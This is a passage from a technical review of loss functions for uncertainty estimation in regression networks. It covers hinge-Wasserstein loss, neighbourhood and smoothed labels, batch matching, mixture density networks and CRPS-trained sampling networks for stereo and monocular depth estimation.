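| Softplus, one label | Hinge, 0.02 | 0.98 | 15.5 | 3.03 | 21.8 |
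| Softplus, one label | Hinge, 0.04 | 1.02 | 15.1 | 3.13 | 21.3 |
| Softplus, neighbourhood labels | Plain W1 | 1.00 | 14.1 | 3.15 | 19.8 |
| Softplus, neighbourhood labels | Hinge, 0.01 | 0.97 | 12.6 | 3.04 | 16.3 |

The gains are much smaller than for horizon lines. With softplus and a margin of 0.01, AUSE improves by 9% over all pixels and by 15% at edges. Accuracy barely changes until the margin reaches 0.04. With softmax, the hinge has very little effect, perhaps because softmax drives weak bins close to zero so easily that exempting them from the loss makes no difference.

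Training on neighbourhood labels with plain W1 gives a lower mean AUSE than training on single labels with the hinge at any margin, although results vary widely between runs. Using the hinge with neighbourhood labels lowers AUSE further. So, at least where neighbouring pixels can supply some of the missing distribution, doing that seems to help more than exempting small probabilities from the loss.

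The choice of uncertainty score affects AUSE almost as much as the hinge does, and changing the score requires no retraining. In a separate comparison over all pixels, Xiong and colleagues found that plain W1 had an AUSE of 17.8 with entropy and 16.1 with variance. The best hinge network had 15.9 with entropy. The hinge still helps when variance is the score, lowering AUSE from 16.1 to 14.9.

The stereo results include no network trained with NLL, and none of the three experiments includes one trained with CRPS. CRPS would be the most natural comparison because, like the hinge-Wasserstein loss, it accounts for the distance between bins, but it needs no margin. The experiments clearly show that the hinge improves on plain W1, but plain W1 is a weak baseline for uncertainty estimation.

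### Where the hinge loss has its minimum

For single labels, the expected hinge loss is an average of the distances *c*ₖ from the section on plain W1, weighted by the trimmed probabilities *p̄*ₖ. It is lowest when all of the trimmed probability is in the median bin, which means that no other bin exceeds the margin. At the mirror pixel, the median bin is the one at 20. The table compares some possible outputs for 96 bins and a margin of 0.01.

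| Predicted distribution | Probability in the bin at 80 | Entropy | Expected hinge loss (px) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.99 at 20, 0.01 at 80 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 0.7 at 20, 0.01 in each of the 30 bins from 50 to 110 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 18 |
| 0.05 at 20, 0.01 in each of the other 95 bins | 0.01 | 4.52 | 18 |
| 0.7 at 20, 0.3 at 80 (the truth) | 0.30 | 0.61 | 25.1 |

The true probabilities have the highest loss in the table. After subtraction they become 0.69 and 0.29, and after renormalisation about 0.704 and 0.296, so the loss is 0.704 × 18 + 0.296 × 42 = 25.1, close to the 25.2 of plain W1. Training on the labels therefore still lowers the peak at 80, as it does without the hinge, and stops lowering it only when that bin has fallen to 0.01. If all of the removed probability moves to 20, the network ends up assigning the mirror a 1% chance instead of 30%.

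Among the outputs with a loss of 18, entropy ranges from zero to nearly 4.56, the maximum for 96 bins. The loss therefore allows very uncertain outputs but doesn't determine how uncertain a network's output will be. That must depend on other things, such as where training started, when it stopped and what the network learned from similar images. An output in the fourth row would be very underconfident, with 95% of its probability outside the most likely bin. Smoothing the labels replaces the spike at the median with a narrow bump but doesn't restore the second peak.

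Another side effect is that the gradient is zero for every label when only one bin exceeds the margin, because a small change in the probabilities doesn't alter *p̄*. This is harmless if the bin is the right one. But if the bin is at 80 and the label is 20, that pixel provides no correction, and the network can recover only by learning from other pixels. Plain W1 with softplus leaves a small gradient in this case.

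Xiong and colleagues say that hinge-Wasserstein is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. The table shows that it is not proper, since a proper rule never gives the true distribution a higher expected loss than another prediction. The claim fails even when the target is the full distribution. Predicting the true distribution then gives a loss of about 0.24 pixels, because trimming changes its weights slightly, while predicting 0.696 at 20 and 0.304 at 80 gives a loss of zero. A prediction with 0.038 at 20, 0.022 at 80 and 0.01 in each of the other 94 bins also has a loss of zero, although it puts 94% of its probability in bins where the true value never falls.

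The line experiment couldn't reveal the problem with the weights, because its two lines were equally likely to receive the label. At even odds, any split of the probability between the two answers has the same expected W1, with or without the hinge. The true distribution is one of many with the lowest loss, so it isn't surprising that hinge networks often showed two peaks. With plain W1, a chance imbalance in the labels is enough to give a single answer the lowest loss. At odds of 70 to 30, a single answer has the lowest expected loss under both losses, so a controlled test of whether the network learns the right weights would need images with uneven odds. Horizon Lines in the Wild and Scene Flow presumably contain many uneven cases, but Xiong and colleagues measured only accuracy and AUSE on those datasets.

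### Is ranking enough?

Xiong and colleagues noticed that the margin with the best CRPS is usually smaller than the one with the best AUSE, and explain that CRPS also rewards sharp distributions. They argue that uncertainty is most commonly used to detect problematic outputs, which is closer to what AUSE measures. In another version of the text, they add that CRPS may be the better measure for other uses.

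This is a reasonable defence for a system that only discards its least certain predictions or sends them to a person. With a margin of 0.02, the hinge loss ranked horizon-line errors much better than NLL, but the defence is weaker at the recommended margin of 0.01, where NLL ranked them better. The defence also doesn't apply to a system that must weigh a 30% chance of an obstacle against the drawbacks of braking, because that decision depends on the probability itself.

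It is also unclear whether the hinge networks are overconfident, underconfident or both. Xiong and colleagues say their loss mitigates overconfidence, but they don't report coverage or a calibration curve. At a margin of 0.015 on the artificial lines, ranking improved while CRPS got worse, as one would expect if the distributions had become too broad. A coverage test would settle this and needs only the single labels that every dataset has.

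Xiong and Per-Erik Forssén, two of the researchers behind the hinge loss, also worked on *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, the study with the two-curve test in which AUSE favoured mean collapse. The study recommends calibration error as the most stable and interpretable of four measures, though it also finds uses for AUSE.

### Follow-up work

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments. Xiong's profile page at Linköping University (*Ziliang Xiong*) lists two papers from 2025, one on predicting collisions in self-driving systems and one on human pose estimation with normalizing flows, a different way to represent a distribution. Neither title suggests a continuation of the work on the hinge loss.

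Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues (2026) also try to make the Wasserstein distance usable, but they pool labels instead of trimming predictions. In *Beyond the Mean*, they train networks that output a single number per input. Their loss adds three terms, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1: the root-mean-square error, the Wasserstein distance between all predictions and all labels in a batch, and a penalty if the predictions span a different range from the labels. A network that predicts 38 for every mirror pixel gets a high second term, because the labels in the batch are 20s and 80s.

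Comparing whole batches avoids the one-label problem, but it matches the wrong distribution for the mirror pixel. The second term is zero if 700 of the 1,000 predictions are 20 and 300 are 80, no matter which pixels get which value. If the pixels look alike, the network can achieve this split only by using irrelevant image details to assign the values effectively at random. Its expected squared error is then 1,512, twice that of predicting 38 everywhere, and it still gives each pixel a single number with no indication of uncertainty.

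Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues wanted to predict how difficult an image is for a classifier, a problem that suits the method better. They found that most images are either easy or hard. The two peaks come mainly from differences between images, so a network that can recognise hard images should produce both. They report a 45% reduction in Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, on complex datasets with two peaks. Their artificial tests are closer to the mirror pixel. In one, the input is roughly the square of the answer, so 4 could mean 2 or −2. Each input in these tests also includes a second feature of pure noise, which a network could use as the coin.

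## Supplying or imitating the missing distribution

Another way to avoid overconfidence is to change the target instead of the loss. Researchers have built substitutes for the ground-truth distribution from neighbouring pixels, from a bell curve around the label and from the labels of similar inputs. Others keep the single labels but compare them with the predictions in batches. Most of these methods widen or split the predictions, but accurate probabilities are harder to get because the substitutes usually depend on weights that a researcher chose.

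### Labels borrowed from neighbouring pixels

At an object's edge, the second possible answer is often the label of a neighbouring pixel. Garg and colleagues use this to build targets with several peaks. In a patch of *k* × *k* pixels, they give the centre pixel's label a weight of 0.8 and divide the other 0.2 among the labels of the remaining pixels. In a 3 × 3 patch with equal shares, each of the eight neighbours gets 0.025. If four neighbours are on the road and four on the mirror, a centre label of 20 becomes a target with 0.9 at 20 and 0.1 at 80, and a centre label of 80 becomes one with 0.9 at 80 and 0.1 at 20.

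The bin offsets let their network predict disparities to a fraction of a pixel without averaging over two surfaces. If the true disparity is 20.6 and the nearest bin is centred on 20, the network can give that bin a high probability and an offset of 0.6. Garg and colleagues found much smaller errors around object boundaries, and the improved depths also helped a system that detects objects in 3D. But they changed the offsets, the Wasserstein loss and the decoding together, so we can't tell from these gains how much the borrowed labels contributed.

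Xiong et al. point out that Garg et al. didn't evaluate uncertainty. In Xiong et al.'s stereo runs, neighbourhood labels improved plain W1's ranking of its errors but not its accuracy, and the hinge improved the ranking further.

The mirror pixel suggests why the ranking improved. W1 still has its minimum at the median, which is now the median of the targets. About 70% of the targets give the mirror a probability of 0.1 and 30% give 0.9, so the best prediction is 0.1. This prediction is too low, but it keeps a second peak, which marks the pixel as uncertain. The table compares this with cross-entropy, whose best prediction is the average of the targets.

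| True probability of 80 px | Best prediction, W1 on single labels | Best prediction, W1 on neighbourhood labels | Best prediction, cross-entropy on neighbourhood labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

With W1, the size of the second peak depends on the centre weight and the layout of the patch, and hardly at all on the true odds. A centre weight of 0.6 would double the peak to 0.2. Cross-entropy matches the true odds fairly well, but it would match them exactly with the single labels alone, so the borrowed labels only add a small bias.

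Borrowing labels from neighbours also adds uncertainty in the wrong places. A pixel that shows only road, one column away from the mirror, has three neighbours on the mirror and is given a 7.5% chance of being mirror. A hair thinner than a pixel may have no labelled neighbour, and a photograph of a horizon has only one label, so there are no neighbours to borrow from. On KITTI, where about 30% of pixels have a label, an average pixel has only two or three labelled neighbours out of eight.

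### Smoothed and maximum-entropy targets

A simpler substitute is a bell curve centred on the label. In *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses*, Imani and White divide the range into bins and give each bin the share of the curve's area that falls inside it. With bins 2 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 2 pixels, a label of 20 in the middle of its bin gives that bin 38%, the bins on either side 24% each and the next two 6% each. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the network's predicted bin probabilities.

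They chose the curve to make predictions more accurate. They describe the target as "selected upfront, by us, rather than being learned", and they use the predicted distribution only to compute its mean. In their experiments, training on this target gave more accurate predictions than training on squared error. Their evidence pointed to easier optimization as the reason, rather than reduced overfitting or better internal features, which they also investigated. The gradient on each bin's score is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so it always lies between −1 and 1. With squared error, a prediction of 20 and a label of 80 give a gradient of magnitude 120.

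Cross-entropy matters for uncertainty because it averages the targets. Over the 1,000 mirror pixels, the average target has one bump around 20 with 70% of the probability and another around 80 with 30%. Smoothing widens these bumps without changing their probabilities. But the mean of this distribution is still 38, so a network that returns the mean still places the pixel in the empty air.

Shukla, Shameem and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Covariance Estimation in Deep Heteroscedastic Regression*, prove that when a Gaussian replaces each label, the network learns the true variance plus the Gaussian's variance. On a smooth wall with a true standard deviation of 1 pixel, smoothing with a standard deviation of 2 pixels gives √(1 + 4), or about 2.2 pixels. Even if the Gaussian has the true variance, the learned variance is twice the correct value. Shukla and colleagues correct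 for this by halving the two terms of the loss that cause it. The learned variance is then the average of the true variance and the Gaussian's, so it is correct only if the Gaussian's variance was chosen correctly.

Some pixels need a much broader target. In stereo, a nearby object often hides part of the background from only one camera, so the other camera's pixels there have no match. In *Predicting Disparity Distributions*, Häger, Persson and Felsberg (2021) train on a maximum-entropy distribution at such pixels. With 96 bins and no other constraint, each bin gets a probability of 1/96. Xiong and colleagues credit this target with better uncertainty estimates, which Häger and colleagues measured with sparsification plots.

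This is sensible if the network can only use matching. But it can also use the surroundings, and a hidden patch next to a mirror usually belongs to the road behind it. Suppose the disparity there is 20 nine times out of ten and any other value the rest of the time. A network that predicted this distribution would have an average NLL of about 0.8, while the uniform target would have 4.6. The target therefore replaces overconfidence with a good deal of underconfidence, which does little harm if the system discards these pixels anyway. It doesn't help with the mirror pixel, which both cameras may see clearly.

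*Constraining Multimodal Distribution for Domain Adaptation in Stereo Matching* (2025) adapts stereo networks to a new kind of unlabelled image, and adds a loss term that penalises uncertainty to push each prediction towards a single peak. This should help accuracy, since soft-argmax returns the mean and a second peak pulls the mean away from the surface. But because the term uses no labels, it can't separate justified uncertainty from unjustified uncertainty. At the mirror pixel, it lowers the entropy from 0.61 towards zero by removing one of the two correct answers.

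### Repeated labels

Several real labels per input would be better than any of these constructions, and synthetic scenes can provide them. *Towards Multimodal Depth Estimation from Light Fields* uses light fields, which are sets of pictures taken from many closely spaced positions. In one of its scenes, a pixel covers both the mesh of a chair and the wooden wall behind it, and the ground truth contains both disparities. A network that output the centre and width of one Laplacian predicted a wrong disparity for this pixel, with high uncertainty. An ensemble that could output several peaks found both surfaces.

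The four values per pixel in the Spring benchmark are similar. In both cases the extra values come from a renderer, which has access to the whole scene. They identify the surfaces in a pixel, which is not quite the same as giving the odds that a laser or an annotator would record each one.

Human answers can vary too, for example when people judge someone's age from a photograph. Imani and White cite a large study of age prediction and classification in which replacing single values with distributions over ambiguous labels significantly improved test accuracy. Those distributions, too, were constructed, by spreading each label over nearby ages.

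A handful of real labels still gives only a rough estimate of the distribution at any one pixel. With five independent labels for the mirror pixel, there is a 17% chance that all five agree and the pixel looks unambiguous. Training with a strictly proper loss also doesn't require several labels per image, because five labels for one image and one label for each of five similar images lead to the same average.

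Repeated labels are more valuable for testing. Two labels per pixel can distinguish the two cases that single labels could not: a probability of 0.7 for a label of 20 at every pixel, and an even mix of pixels with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. In the first case, the two labels should disagree at 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pixels, and in the second at the average of 18% and 50%, which is 34%. A few thousand pairs would be enough to tell the cases apart, provided the labels are independent. Annotators who all follow the same rule about hidden handles would always agree, and a laser that scans the same spot twice from the same position would give nearly the same label both times.

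### Estimating the spread from similar inputs

When inputs don't have repeated labels, the labels of similar inputs can substitute for them. Shukla and colleagues do this for networks that output a mean and a covariance, a table of the variances of several quantities and how they vary together. For human pose, the quantities might be the horizontal and vertical positions of a wrist. For each training input, they compute the covariance of the labels of nearby inputs. Closer neighbours count more, with closeness measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely the inputs spread in each direction. This covariance serves as a pseudo-label, an estimated target used in place of an observed one.

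The network needs a loss that compares two Gaussians, and Shukla and colleagues chose the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. For a single quantity with label *y* and pseudo-label *s* for the standard deviation, it is

(μ − *y*)² + (σ − *s*)².

If a network is trained on bare labels, the same distance leads it to predict a spike at the mean, because *s*, and therefore the best σ, is zero. With a pseudo-label, the best σ is *s*. The formula also separates fitting the mean from fitting σ. In NLL and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the squared error of the mean enters the estimate of the variance, so large errors dominate the gradients early in training, when the mean is still poorly estimated. Shukla and colleagues found that the Kullback-Leibler divergence did worse for this reason even when they supplied the covariance.

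When the network predicts several quantities, computing the exact distance requires an eigendecomposition, a matrix calculation that can make training unstable. They therefore derived an upper bound that avoids it. They report that their method needs less computation than the best existing methods and is about as accurate.

Since σ learns only from *s*, its uncertainty estimates can be no better than the pseudo-labels. If the neighbourhood of a mirror pixel contains only other mirror pixels, *s* is the correct 27.5 pixels. If half of the neighbours are ordinary road pixels, only 15% of the labels are 80 and *s* falls to 21.4. The road pixels in that neighbourhood, where the spread should be close to zero, may get about the same value. The pseudo-labels therefore depend heavily on the features used to measure distance, because images with similar features can still differ in how uncertain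 their labels are.

Even with perfect pseudo-labels, the mirror pixel's mean stays at 38. The method corrects only the width of a single bell curve. To recover two peaks, it would have to store the neighbours' labels themselves.

### Matching a batch of predictions to a batch of labels

The batch loss of Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues also pools labels, but it compares them with the network's predictions, which are one number per input. Sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank gives the Wasserstein distance between them.

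For ten mirror pixels, seven labelled 20 and three labelled 80, predicting 38 everywhere gives an average gap of 25.2 pixels. Predicting 80 for three of the pixels labelled 20, and 20 for the other seven pixels, gives a distance of zero, even though six of the ten predictions are off by 60 pixels. Only the other main term of the loss, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), penalises these errors.

The balance between the two terms determines what the network predicts. Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues rescale the labels to a standard deviation of 1 and turn each term *D* into *D* / (1 + *D*). On a dataset of mirror pixels alone, predicting the mean everywhere gives 0.50 for RMSE and 0.48 for the distance, while assigning 20 and 80 at random in the right proportions gives 0.59 and 0. Random assignment therefore has the lower total loss at their default distance weight of 1, but predicting the mean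 has the lower loss at weights below about 0.18. This fits the "tuning trap" they describe, in which an automatic search for the weight often picked a low one and the predictions moved back towards the mean.

Their first experiment shows the trade-off on two artificial datasets. One is the squared-answer test from the previous section. In the other, the answers lie on a circle, so each input has one answer on the upper arc and one on the lower. The figures are averages over both datasets.

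| Method | RMSE | Wasserstein distance to the labels | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.70 | 2.20 | 0.72 |
| Batch matching, tuned weight | 2.62 | 1.80 | 0.63 |
| Batch matching, default weight | 3.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Mixture network | 3.82 | 1.61 | 0.54 |

At the default weight, the distance to the labels falls from 2.20 to 0.30, so the histogram of predictions looks almost right, but RMSE rises from 2.70 to 3.65. Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues concluded that the distance alone was enough to separate the peaks, without the added penalty on the range of the predictions.

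A good histogram doesn't show how uncertain any particular prediction is. For example, one road scene might have 1,000 mirror pixels, each with a 70% chance of being 20 and a 30% chance of being 80, while another has 700 clear road pixels and 300 clear mirror pixels. An ideal batch-matching network returns 700 values of 20 and 300 of 80 for both. Every value can be correct in the second scene, but in the first a value is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 70% for always answering 20. Nothing in the output distinguishes the two scenes. Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues nevertheless present the method as a tool for estimating aleatoric uncertainty.

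The claim is easier to defend for their original problem of predicting a classifier's errors, where the predicted number is itself a warning. But the network has to pick out the right images, and the results on individual images are weak. The errors it predicts lie between 0 and 1, so the reported RMSE values above 1 must refer to the rescaled labels, where always predicting the average would score about 1. On the four datasets with two peaks, the network trained on squared error scored 1.114 and the one trained with the default batch loss scored 1.208. Both did worse than always predicting the average, although the batch loss did better than random assignment, which would score about 1.41. The 45% drop in Jensen-Shannon divergence on these datasets is therefore mostly an improvement in the shape of the histogram.

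Matching over a batch can be more informative when it includes uncertainty. *Learning the Distribution of Errors in Stereo Matching* (Chen, Wang and Mordohai, 2023) adds a loss term that pulls the distribution of a stereo network's reported uncertainties towards the distribution of its actual errors. It approximates both with soft histograms, which count each value partly towards neighbouring bins so that training can use the gradient. This term would penalise a network whose uncertainties are all ten times too small.

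Like batch matching, it can miss uncertainties assigned to the wrong pixels, since shuffling them among the pixels leaves the histogram unchanged. Its target is also slightly wrong. If every pixel has bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1, the correct uncertainty is 1 everywhere, but the sizes of the errors range from 0 to about 3, and the uncertainties would have to vary as widely to match them. f-Cal, the batch constraint from Bhatt and colleagues, avoids this second problem because it divides each error by its reported standard deviation before pooling.

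### Were the mixture networks unstable?

Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues present batch matching as an alternative to mixture networks, which output several weighted peaks for each input. They attribute the mixture network's RMSE of 3.82 to "severe optimization instability", but simple arithmetic suggests another explanation.

In both artificial datasets, the two answers for an input are equally likely and have opposite signs, so the best prediction under squared error is zero for every input. Predicting zero scores 1.73 on the first dataset and about 3.54 on the second. The average is 2.64, close to the squared-error network's 2.70.

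Even a network that had learned both answers perfectly would have a higher expected squared error if it returned one of them at random than if it returned their mean. A random draw from the correct distribution has twice the expected squared error of the mean, because the draw and the label each contribute the full variance. Its RMSE is therefore higher by a factor of √2, and 2.70 × √2 is 3.82, the mixture network's score. The default batch loss has an RMSE of 3.65, which is nearly as high. Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues excuse that figure on the grounds that networks with a lower RMSE get it by collapsing to an average, and the same reasoning should apply to the mixture network.

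Whether it does depends on how they reduced the mixture to a single number, which they don't specify. Random draws from a correct mixture would also reproduce the histogram of the labels, with a distance near zero, but the measured distance was 1.61. Returning the centre of the heaviest peak fits both figures better. The two peaks should have equal weight, so tiny fitting errors decide which is heavier, and the network can return the peak on the same side for long stretches of inputs. It would still be wrong half the time, with the same RMSE as a random draw. The distance would be about 2.3 if it always returned the positive answer and close to zero if it returned each answer equally often. If they returned the mixture's mean instead, an RMSE of 3.82 would be a real failure, since the mean of a correct mixture scores 2.64.

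Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues provide some independent evidence of instability. They cite earlier work that found mixture networks hard to train, and in their own plots the mixture's peaks are shifted and too tall. On four real datasets with two peaks, the mixture's RMSE was 0.525, compared with 0.346 for squared error. The ratio is 1.52, slightly more than √2, so some of the error is probably genuine. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the mixture network had two shared hidden layers, while the others had four, with batch normalization and dropout.

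On a bicycle-rental dataset with three peaks, the same kind of mixture network had by far the lowest RMSE, 0.069 compared with 0.131 for squared error, and matched the labels best on both distribution measures. The mixture had five components, so Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues' explanation that mixtures do well when the number of components equals the number of peaks doesn't hold.

All of these distribution measures pool single numbers, so they don't reward a mixture for giving the right odds at each input, as CRPS would. At the mirror pixel, a batch-matching network that assigns 20 and 80 at random has an expected CRPS of 25.2, compared with 18 for a network that always answers 20 and 12.6 for a mixture with the correct weights.

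## Learning several answers from single labels with likelihood and CRPS

A network can learn the correct odds without a constructed target if its loss is strictly proper and similar inputs have different labels. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and CRPS are strictly proper, so their expected values at the mirror pixel are lowest when the network predicts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers have used them to train networks that output bins, mixtures of peaks or sets of samples.

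### Why one label per input can be enough

Bian and colleagues argue that a network can learn several possible depths for a pixel even if each training pixel has only one labelled depth. Edge pixels that look alike get different labels, depending on how much of each pixel the foreground covers, so together their labels include the depths of both surfaces. Kelen, Jung and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for regression in general in *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression*. Supervised learning already relies on similar inputs having similar outputs, and this is enough for a network to combine their labels.

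All pixels share the network's parameters, so an update for one mirror pixel also changes the output at others with similar features, and nobody has to list which pixels are alike. Having more such pixels gives a more precise estimate of the share labelled 80. The standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 pixels and 6.5 with 50.

Kelen and colleagues tested the idea on the *Mona Lisa*. The input was a pixel's row number and the output was its column number, with brighter pixels sampled more often. Each training example had a single column, but a good network should learn the brightness profile of the whole row. Their best network reproduced the painting in fine detail after 2,000 passes through the data. This is an easy case for pooling, because neighbouring rows of a painting are similar and the input is a single number.

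To learn several answers, the network needs labels that vary. Labels for glass may not, so Bian and colleagues' version for transparent objects needed training scenes with both depths labelled. The network also has to treat similar pixels alike. If it can distinguish all 1,000 mirror pixels, it could memorise each label instead, which is a problem with overfitting rather than the loss.

### Cross-entropy over bins

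When a network predicts a probability for each bin, NLL is the same as cross-entropy. Imani and White show that their smoothed loss becomes this cross-entropy as the bell curve around the label narrows to zero width.

The gradient shows how the network learns the odds. Suppose the network gives 80 pixels a probability of *q* and 20 pixels the rest. Each label of 20 pushes the score for 80 down with strength *q*, and each label of 80 pushes it up with strength 1 − *q*. Over the 1,000 mirror pixels, the total push is 700*q* down and 300(1 − *q*) up, and these are equal when *q* is 0.3. Under plain W1, a label of either kind pushes equally hard, so the probability always moves toward the more frequent label.

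Cross-entropy doesn't require anyone to choose the number of peaks or their shape. But it ignores the distance between bins, so with few labels the predicted probabilities can be ragged. Smoothing the labels helps. Xu and colleagues' loss for stereo goes further. As Tosi and colleagues describe in their survey, it builds the target from a window around each pixel, grouping the disparities there into clusters and placing a Laplacian peak on each. The network then returns a disparity from the dominant peak.

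Training with cross-entropy still often produced overconfident estimates on Xiong and colleagues' artificial images with two lines. Each image had one fixed label throughout training, so the network may have memorised which line the label matched.

### How a mixture divides up the labels

A mixture density network outputs several curves, each with a weight π, a centre μ and a width *b*. If the curves are Laplacians, the density at a label *y* is

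*p*(*y*) = sum of πₖ × *p*ₖ(*y*), where *p*ₖ(*y*) = exp(−|*y* − μₖ| / *b*ₖ) / 2*b*ₖ,

and the loss is −log *p*(*y*). Bian and colleagues explain the effect of one label through each component's responsibility, which is its share of the density at that label:

γₖ = πₖ × *p*ₖ(*y*) / *p*(*y*).

This is the probability, according to the current mixture, that component *k* produced the label. It appears in the gradient because of the logarithm. The derivative of −log *p*(*y*) with respect to μₖ is −πₖ / *p*(*y*) times the derivative of *p*ₖ(*y*). The derivative of *p*ₖ(*y*) equals *p*ₖ(*y*) times the derivative of its logarithm, so the result is

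−γₖ × (the derivative of log *p*ₖ(*y*)) = −γₖ × sign(*y* − μₖ) / *b*ₖ.

The gradient for each component's centre and width is therefore what it would be if that component were the only one, multiplied by its responsibility γₖ. The weights πₖ come from a softmax over raw scores, and the gradient for each score is πₖ − γₖ.

Suppose a half-trained network has a road component centred on 22 pixels and a mirror component centred on 78. Each has a width of 2 pixels and a weight of 0.5. The label is 20, and the step size is 0.1.

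| | Road component | Mirror component |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the label | almost 1 | less than one in a trillion |
| Centre before and after | 22 → 21.95 | 78 → 78 |
| Weight before and after | 0.5 → 0.525 | 0.5 → 0.475 |

The road component moves towards the label, and the mirror component loses some weight but stays where it is. A label of 80 does the reverse. Once the components are this far apart, the average gradient on the mirror's score is its weight minus 0.3, just as with bins, so the weight settles at 0.3.

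The separation requires widths that are small compared with the gap. With widths of 30 pixels, the mirror component would have 13% responsibility for the same label, so road labels would keep pulling it towards the road.

A mixture also avoids the ramps that single-output networks draw at edges because their output varies smoothly. Tosi and colleagues point out in *SMD-Nets* that the mixture's weight, centres and widths can vary smoothly across the image while the selected disparity jumps. Along the row of pixels from the road to the mirror, the centres can stay near 20 and 80 while the mirror's weight climbs from 0 to 1, and the output switches from one centre to the other partway along.

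Their network returns the centre with the highest density. As with the tallest bin, this can be the centre of a narrow peak even when a broader peak is more probable.

### Four depths per pixel in Depth Anything 3 and VGGT

Bian and colleagues replaced only the final layer of these two large depth networks. The new layer outputs a depth, a confidence and a weight for each of four mixture components. A fifth component, fixed at a very large depth, represents the sky. They trained the published networks further on synthetic scenes for about 11,000 steps. To get a single depth, the network computes the density of the whole mixture at each of the four predicted depths and returns the one where the density is highest.

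For Depth Anything 3, the average distance from a predicted edge point to the nearest true point fell from 57 to 25 millimetres on the NRGBD dataset, from 41 to 35 on 7Scenes, and from 42 to 31 on HiRoom. VGGT improved by similar amounts, from 60 to 28 millimetres on NRGBD. The default version uses Gaussian components on the logarithm of depth, but Laplacian components did about as well at edges.

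The new layer has more outputs than the old one, and the extra outputs alone could have helped. Bian and colleagues tested this by training other versions of Depth Anything 3 on the same data.

| Version of Depth Anything 3 | Edge error, NRGBD (mm) | Edge error, HiRoom (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 42 |
| One depth output, further training | 54 | 38 |
| Several outputs, absolute error on a single answer | 50 | 39 |
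| Several outputs, squared error on a single answer | 56 | 46.5 |
| Several outputs, mixture NLL | 25 | 31 |

On NRGBD, further training accounts for 3 millimetres of the 32-millimetre reduction in error, and the extra outputs account for another 4. The remaining 25 come from the mixture, which combines a new loss with a new way of choosing the final depth. When Bian and colleagues returned the trained mixture's weighted mean instead of choosing one component, the error rose from 25 to 114 millimetres, twice that of the original network. Mixture training doesn't reward an accurate mean, and a component with a small weight but a distant centre can shift the mean a long way.

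Accuracy improved at edges but fell slightly over whole reconstructed scenes, where the average error of Depth Anything 3 rose from 10 to 11 millimetres on NRGBD and from 11 to 14 on HiRoom. On video, the model improved on two of three datasets. Its speed fell from about 37 to 33 frames per second.

Bian and colleagues also put a mixture into the last stage of Marigold V2, a depth estimator built on an image generator, but this reduced the edge error by only about 7%. The edge error compares each prediction with the closest true value in a small neighbourhood, so slightly displaced edges add little error even without the mixture.

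The blur test is harder for the networks because none of them had trained on blurred images. The mixture's lead grew as the images became blurrier. In the strongest setting, Bian and colleagues shrank each picture to an eighth of its width and height before enlarging it again. In the published examples, the mixture still produces clean edges, while Depth Anything 3 produces thick bands of flying points.

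But the error measure favours a network that always picks a surface. If an edge pixel shows the mirror and the network places it on the road, the nearest true road point is probably only a pixel or two away, so the measured error is tiny. A flying point at 10 metres is several metres from both surfaces, so its error is large. The test is convincing evidence that mixtures avoid the empty space between surfaces, but much weaker evidence about whether they pick the right surface.

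It also doesn't show whether the weights are right. Bian and colleagues report no calibration curve, NLL or coverage for their mixtures. A network that gave the road a weight of 0.99 at every mirror pixel would return the same depth, and get the same edge error, as one that gave it the correct 0.7. Their closest test of the weights is sky detection, in which the heaviest component decides whether a pixel counts as sky. On two film sequences, this matched the true sky region about as well as a dedicated network did. On a third, where sky filled most of the frame, it found almost none of the sky; the training data had no such scenes.

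A direct test would need only ordinary labels. An evaluator could collect edge pixels where the network gives the nearer surface a weight of about 0.3, then count how many of their labels lie on that surface.

### Networks that output samples

Kelen and colleagues avoid choosing a shape for the distribution. Their network receives random numbers along with the input. Its last few layers run many times with different random numbers, and each run returns one possible answer. At the mirror pixel, a well-trained network would return about 20 in 70% of runs and about 80 in the rest.

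The loss is CRPS, computed as the samples' average distance to the label minus half their average distance to one another. The first term pulls every sample towards the label, and the second pushes the samples apart. A sample at 50 pixels lies above 70% of the mirror pixel's labels. Averaged over the labels, training moves that sample down if fewer than 70% of the other samples are below it, and up if more are. The two terms balance only when the proportion of samples below it matches the proportion of labels below it.

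The way the formula averages the distances between samples affects the uncertainty. With *n* samples, the obvious method is to divide the sum of the distances by *n*². This average includes the distance from each sample to itself, which is always zero, so it makes the samples look closer together than they are. Kelen and colleagues divide by *n*(*n* − 1) instead. For independent samples, dividing by *n*² makes a network overconfident because it weakens the part of the loss that pushes the samples apart, although Kelen and colleagues write that it makes a network underconfident. At the mirror pixel, dividing by *n*² would give a best probability for 80 of 10% with two samples and about 28% with ten. With one sample, the second part of the loss vanishes and only absolute error remains, so the probability falls to zero.

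In the *Mona Lisa* test, the simplest sampling network lost much of the detail, and a mixture with 100 components learned quickly but remained blurry. The successful network had several groups of outputs and gave each sample its own weight. Weights help with rare answers, which a plain sampling network seldom produces during training and so is seldom corrected on.

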